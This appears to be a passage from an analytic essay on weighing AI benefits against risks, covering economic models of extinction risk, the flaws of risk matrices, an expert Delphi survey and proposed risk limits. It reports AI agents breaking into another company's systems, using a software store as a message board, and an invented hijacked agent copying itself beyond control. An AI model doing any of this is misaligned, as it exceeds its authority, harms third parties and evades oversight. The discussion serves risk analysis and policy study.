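Genewein and colleagues expect falling costs to make today's AI abilities a cheap commodity, a shift they call cognitive industrialization. That could bring large benefits without superintelligence, even if the best models never improved again.

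### Growth against a chance of extinction

The case for superintelligence rests on benefits that nobody can measure yet. It is still possible to ask how much risk a given benefit would justify. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, sets out the trade-off. In the simplest version, an AI makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g but brings a yearly chance δ of human extinction. It is worth using for longer as long as:

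δ × v < g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from extinction and the right side is the gain from growth. Economists estimate that a year of an average American's life is worth about $250,000, and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so Jones sets v at 6.

If the AI raised growth to 10% a year, society should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7% (10 divided by 6, the starting value of v). If the risk were 2%, society should never start using the AI. If the risk were 1%, society should start, but v rises as people get richer and have more to lose, and society should stop when v reaches 10.

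How soon that happens depends on the value of extra consumption to people who are already well off. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, then:

v = 6 + ln(c)

This reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 67%. On these assumptions, becoming 55 times richer justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction.

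If each doubling instead adds only half as much as the one before, then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer. Society should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk of extinction. Jones invented the yearly risks to illustrate the model, so it mainly shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions. In the earlier case, raising δ from 1% to 2% cuts the time society should use AI from 40 years to zero.

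In a fuller version, the AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start and may also lengthen people's lives. It is worth adopting if the risk is below a cutoff:

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without the AI ÷ welfare with it)

The table gives some of Jones's cutoffs. Halving the death rate means cutting it from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Value of each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption |
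|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the two lower rows, longer life justifies far more risk than wealth does, because well-being from consumption has a ceiling there. Even unlimited wealth adds little, whereas a longer life adds more years to enjoy.

Jones compares this AI with a world of ordinary 2% growth and no medical revolution. If safer tools could also lengthen lives, the cutoff would fall, so the dispute over tools can matter as much as the dispute over extinction. In the middle row, welfare is 325 units without the AI and 458 with fast growth and half the death rate, which gives the 29% cutoff. If tools alone halved the death rate, welfare without the riskier AI would be 438, and the cutoff would drop to about 4% (1 − 438 ÷ 458). If tools achieved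 half of that reduction in the death rate, the cutoff would drop to about 18%.

Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the cutoffs. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer.

### Whether to launch superintelligence early

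In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his first calculation, he ignores timing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

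That number depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33% (1 − 40/60). Genewein and colleagues warn that even ASI might be unable to cure ageing. If it had a 10% chance of finding a cure, and lifespans stayed the same if it failed, the expected lifespan after a safe launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%. With a 1% chance of a cure, the break-even risk would be 25%.

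A break-even risk of 97% doesn't mean that people should launch at 97%, because they can wait for better safety research. Each year of waiting costs lives, though. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% now, 15% next year and 13% the year after, and 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime:

| Launch | Chance of living to see the launch | Chance that it goes well | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 80% | 80.0% |
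| After one year | 97.5% | 85% | 82.9% |
| After two years | 95.1% | 87% | 82.7% |

Waiting one year is best here, since a second year would lose more lives than the extra safety would save. In most of Bostrom's more detailed models, the best delay is between a few months and a few years. He often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He recommends longer delays if people care less about the distant future or value extra years of life less once they have lived many.

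A medical breakthrough from specialized AI would also justify waiting. Bostrom imagines that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then lead to about as many deaths as a delay of under ten years would now. He thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely to arrive quickly because new treatments have to pass long trials. Rentosertib's slow progress towards approval supports this view, but treatments designed by a superintelligence might need trials too.

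The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of human extinction in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom says that he has postponed the question of future generations and that his models don't by themselves justify any policy. Häggström replies that what a researcher chooses to publish first still matters, because politicians and company leaders may act on it.

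Häggström's strongest objection is that a heart patient consents to their own surgery, whereas whoever launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Saving five minutes is trivial compared with gaining centuries of life, but the driver at least asks the passengers. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom could correctly answer that delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it, but that is a reason to ask them, which his paper doesn't discuss.

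### Who gains and who bears the risk

People can differ greatly from the average in how much risk they should accept. Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should, other things being equal, prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones likewise finds that poorer people should accept more risk for growth. In the version of his model where each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the last, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. For someone with twice the average, the limit is 0.8%.

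Those limits assume that everyone's consumption grows equally fast. On this model, a poor person who received none of the growth would have no reason to accept any of the risk. Aguirre points out that companies are racing to capture a large share of the world's economic output, which is about $100 trillion a year, by replacing human labour. A company that captured 5% of that output would take in $5 trillion a year. Its owners would face the same chance of extinction as everybody else for a much larger reward, so they could rationally favour a launch that most people should oppose.

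Narrow AI can divide gains and risks unfairly too. Volunteers in the rentosertib trial chose to take the drug's risks, and some may benefit from it. With COMPAS, a court gets a quick assessment, while the defendant is the one harmed if the score is wrong.

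## Whether risk ratings can be compared and added up

Anyone who uses the three-row table to weigh gains and risks has to compare its cells, for example to decide whether a high risk of prejudice is worse than a medium security risk, or whether two medium risks add up to a high one. Neither question can be answered from the ratings, because they rank the risks but don't measure how far apart they are.

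Risk managers have the same problem with the risk matrix, a grid that turns likelihood and severity ratings into a priority. Organizations use these matrices in fields as different as counterterrorism and highway construction, and national and international standards have encouraged them to. But Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that few researchers had checked whether the matrices improve decisions.

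### What a coarse scale hides

Suppose a matrix has three levels of likelihood and three of severity, and multiplies the two scores:

| Score | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10% | Under 10 units of harm |
| 2 | 10% to 50% | 10 to 1,000 units |
| 3 | Over 50% | Over 1,000 units |

Three invented hazards then get these results:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix score | Expected harm |
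|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 90% | 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1.8 |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 10,000 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 200 |
| In between | 30% | 50 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 15 |

The first two hazards get the same score, although the second's expected harm is more than 100 times the first's. The third gets the highest score, although its expected harm is less than a tenth of the second's. Cox finds that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

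One problem is that 1, 2 and 3 are only labels, which give an order but no distances. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues against such scales in general. If the severity labels were 1, 10 and 1,000, their order would be the same, but the three hazards would score 3, 1,000 and 20, and the rare, severe hazard would move from joint last place to first.

Cox warns that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. For example, suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and add up to 0.75 for every hazard, with anything above 0.5 counting as high. A hazard that is high on one scale is rated medium, and a hazard that is low on both is rated low. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is therefore medium, with an expected harm of 0.035. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35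 is low, but its expected harm is 0.14. Every low hazard in this example has a higher expected harm than every medium one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

AI risks partly fit this pattern. Prejudice is common and each case does limited harm, while a permanent loss of control has never happened but would be extremely severe.

Cox also worked out when a matrix will agree with a ranking by expected harm, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers. At a minimum, every hazard with a high rating should have a greater expected harm than every hazard with a low one. The lowest band of likelihood makes this difficult because it starts at zero, so it includes hazards with almost no expected harm, however severe they would be. A table's author who calls a takeover by superintelligence "very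 unlikely" could mean one chance in 100 or one in a billion. With 8 billion people at risk, the expected number of deaths is 80 million in the first case and eight in the second, so no single rating suits both.

Matrices can also misdirect spending. Suppose a budget can cover either eliminating the frequent, mild hazard above or halving the likelihood of the rare, severe one. Eliminating the mild hazard prevents 1.8 units of expected harm and removes a score of 3 from the matrix. Halving the likelihood of the severe hazard prevents 100 units, but its score stays at 3, so a manager who looked only at scores would see no improvement.

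### The case for matrices, and two repairs

Talbot (2018), a risk management practitioner, accepts that matrices can mislead, especially when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. He defends matrices mainly as a way to run a meeting, because they keep a group on track and get its members to discuss each risk. He thinks this discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a reply to the critics, he says their findings are mostly valid within the scope of their studies, but compares those studies to laboratory tests of a drug's lethal dose, which don't reflect how people take the drug. People who fill in a real matrix often know much more about the hazards than the scores record.

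This defence works better for the people who make a risk-benefit table than for its readers. The makers may learn a lot from arguing about whether Fable 5.2 is narrow or general, but a reader who sees only the word "high" learns none of it. Publishing the reasons beside each rating would help.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* proposes replacing the ratings with numerical ranges and probability distributions. It also recommends ratio scales, on which twice the number means twice the harm. This approach is close to the Oxford proposal for tiers based on expected harm. Expected harms in the same unit can be added together, even if one hazard makes another more likely, as long as nobody counts the same harm twice. But the numbers are hard to find, and for superintelligence, a precise figure could give readers more confidence than the evidence justifies.

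Wolters Kluwer, a commercial publisher, suggests spending less time deciding whether a likelihood is a 3 or a 4. Reviewers would instead map possible accidents, identify the controls that should prevent them and check that those controls are reliable. At Knight Capital, reviewers might have looked for a check that all eight servers had the same code, a warning that staff would act on and a quick way to stop orders. They could have found all three missing without estimating the chance of an accident. However, this method covers only accidents that somebody has imagined, and OpenAI evidently hadn't planned for agents that used a software store as a message board.

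### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The study by Saeri and colleagues, in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks, comes closer to the numerical repair. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Every participant had at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial pieces of research, and rated only the risks they knew about. Of the participants, 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, 100 in discrimination, 103 in AI security vulnerabilities and 125 in misalignment.

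For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias |
| 2: Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
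| 3: Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination |
| 4: Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5: Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression across the world |

Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million would be severe on this scale. But it falls in the lowest degree of Apollo Research's scale for loss of control and is far too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. "Severe" ratings from different schemes therefore can't be compared directly in a table.

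The experts rated every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
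|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three at 11% or 12% in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

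The expert panel gave misalignment, the closest match to loss of control in the three-row table, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual and 9% with mitigations. It put discrimination and AI security vulnerabilities each between 5% and 10% with mitigations, so its estimates for the three risks were then within a few points of one another. The table separates the same risks much more sharply, but its cells can't be matched to the panel's estimates because the experts rated AI as a whole rather than each type of AI.

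Experts' written comments show sharp disagreements that the averages hide. For discrimination, one expert put 70 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and none on "catastrophic". Another thought it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. That figure falls in a gap in the scale between "severe" and "catastrophic", but five years at that rate would cost $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic.

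Some experts thought the risk of misalignment implausible because current AI has no goals of its own, while others thought it unlikely but possibly "rapidly catastrophic". They all answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The harms of AI may be as unevenly shared as the gains. The experts named information, national security and finance as the most vulnerable sectors, and considered health care highly vulnerable to discrimination. They thought users and the public would suffer most from AI risks, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing those risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

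### How far the percentages can be trusted

A catastrophe in this study could be mass death, a financial loss or something intangible, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, experts were to use the highest level that any of the possible harms reached. A loss of $100 billion that killed nobody would therefore count the same as a million deaths. Jones uses a value of $250,000 for a year of life. At that value, the deaths of a million people with 40 years left would be a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times as much as the financial catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

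The average severities have the same fault as the scores in a risk matrix, so the full spread of points is more informative. If an expert is certain that a risk will cause substantial harm, its average is 3, the same as for a risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. But the first would cost at most $100 million, while the second would have an expected cost of at least $50 billion. This may be why competitive dynamics ties with dangerous capabilities on average severity, even though its chance of causing a catastrophe is five points lower.

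The percentages are beliefs that nobody has checked against outcomes. Saeri and colleagues caution that experts often give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these were for a much worse catastrophe, such as the death of 800 million people.

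Adding up the percentages also doesn't give the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent, but only 10% if they all happened together or not at all. The experts weren't asked about combinations, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against merging the estimates into a single figure because the categories overlap and may affect one another.

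In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8% picked it. If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5% would have chosen each one. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity. Experts may worry about harms that the severity scale captures poorly, or prominent risks outside their own fields may have swayed them. Either way, anyone making a table has to decide which ranking to use for each cell.

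### The risks without a column

The 24 risks come from the AI Risk Repository, in which Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 published lists and frameworks. They could place 1,506 of these in the 24 groups, and the rest lacked detail or weren't really risks. The groups show how much a table with three risk columns leaves out:

| Column | Closest groups | Groups that partly fit |
|---|---|---|
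| Loss of control | Misalignment | Dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; multi-agent risks; loss of human agency |
| Prejudice | Discrimination; unequal performance | Toxic content |
| Security vulnerabilities | AI security vulnerabilities | Loss of privacy |
| None | | The other 14, including false information, fraud, overreliance, unemployment and environmental harm |

Of the five risks that the Delphi panel considered most severe, only dangerous capabilities fits any of the three risk columns, and it fits only partly. A system could therefore be rated low in every risk column and still be useful for fraud or propaganda. But a table with three rows and 24 risk columns would have 72 cells, not counting benefits, and few people could read it quickly.

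The groups also overlap. If an AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the case could go under either weapons or dangerous capabilities. Slattery and colleagues assigned each risk to the group that suited it best, which prevents double counting in their database. But the Delphi experts could have had the same disaster in mind when they gave those two groups 21.0% and 21.5%.

Slattery and colleagues also classified each risk by whether people or AI cause it, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it occurs before or after release. In 21% of the risks they coded, the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI. The break-in at Hugging Face is one such case, because the agents chose to attack but OpenAI had weakened their safeguards. Such cases make it harder to defend the three-row table on the grounds that people cause the harm from narrow AI, while more advanced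 systems cause it themselves.

The published lists are of little use for that table anyway, because only four of the 74 were specifically about AGI and 27 didn't define the kind of AI they covered. How often the lists mention a risk is also a poor guide to its importance. Only 7% mentioned risks from interactions between AI agents, though OpenAI's agents illustrated this kind of risk in July.

### How one risk leads to another

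Separate columns suggest separate dangers, but a security breach can cause a loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats catastrophes as pathways with several stages, so that people can plan safeguards for each stage. In an invented example, an attacker has a 5% chance of hijacking a company's agent in a given year. After a hijacking, there is a 20% chance that the attacker copies the agent to other computers. If that happens, there is a 10% chance that nobody can stop the copies. The chance of the whole chain is:

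0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Halving the chance at any stage halves the total, so the company can improve whichever stage is cheapest. Better filters against hijacking would reduce the risk in two columns. If the table's author credits the filters only under security, the table will understate their value. The author would also overstate the total harm by counting the runaway copies in full under both security and loss of control.

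The order can also be reversed. In July, OpenAI lost control of its agents, which then breached another company's security. A breach can also lead to prejudice, for example if an attacker plants false records in the data that a hiring program learns from.

Some risks make several others worse at once. In Kristin Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Suppose companies race in half of all years, and two kinds of disaster each have a 20% chance in a racing year and a 2% chance in a calm one. Each then has an average chance of 11%, and if they were independent across all years, both would happen in 1.2% of years (0.11 × 0.11). Because racing raises both, the true figure is 2.0% (half of 0.2² plus half of 0.02²). Multiplying the two averages would therefore underestimate the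 chance of both disasters happening together, when people would be least able to cope with either.

### A tolerable probability for each risk

A regulator could avoid adding up risks by setting a separate limit for each. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they keep each risk below such a limit. They offer these figures as illustrations:

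| Risk | Tolerable probability |
|---|---|
| Widespread loss of control | 1 in 100,000 |
| A major national security risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks | 1 in 100,000 |
| Widespread, significant increases in discrimination | 1 in 10,000 |
| An unprecedented concentration of power | 1 in 1,000 |

Designers of US nuclear reactors already have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, which is about a 0.05% chance over five years. The Delphi panel's 9% estimate for misalignment, even with mitigations, is 180 times as high. The two events are different, and the 9% is only a belief. Still, the gap helps explain why the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

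Separate limits still involve a comparison between risks. If the tolerable expected harm were the same for every risk, these limits would imply that a widespread loss of control is only ten times as bad as a widespread increase in discrimination. Few people would agree if the loss of control meant extinction. Wasil and colleagues say that their figures don't rank the risks by overall priority, but a regulator who put such limits into law would have to defend the ratios between them.

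The limits also need a time period, which the illustrations lack. They need a rule about whom they cover because ten developers that each ran a 1-in-100,000 risk would together run a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

Proving that a risk is so small would be very hard. By the same reasoning as for shutdown drills, a developer would need about 300,000 realistic tests without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. Wasil and colleagues therefore want evidence beyond a model's behaviour, including evidence about its internal workings. In one proposed test, developers would have to tell deceptive models from honest ones that gave identical answers, using only information from inside the models. Regulators would also examine the company's information security, safety culture and emergency plans.

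Setting a tolerable probability makes more sense for loss of control than for prejudice. A widespread loss of control either happens or doesn't, so a regulator can ask how likely it is. Prejudice is already happening, so it is more useful to measure how much of it there is. For a tool like COMPAS, a regulator could limit the gap between groups' error rates, after deciding which kind of error to equalize.
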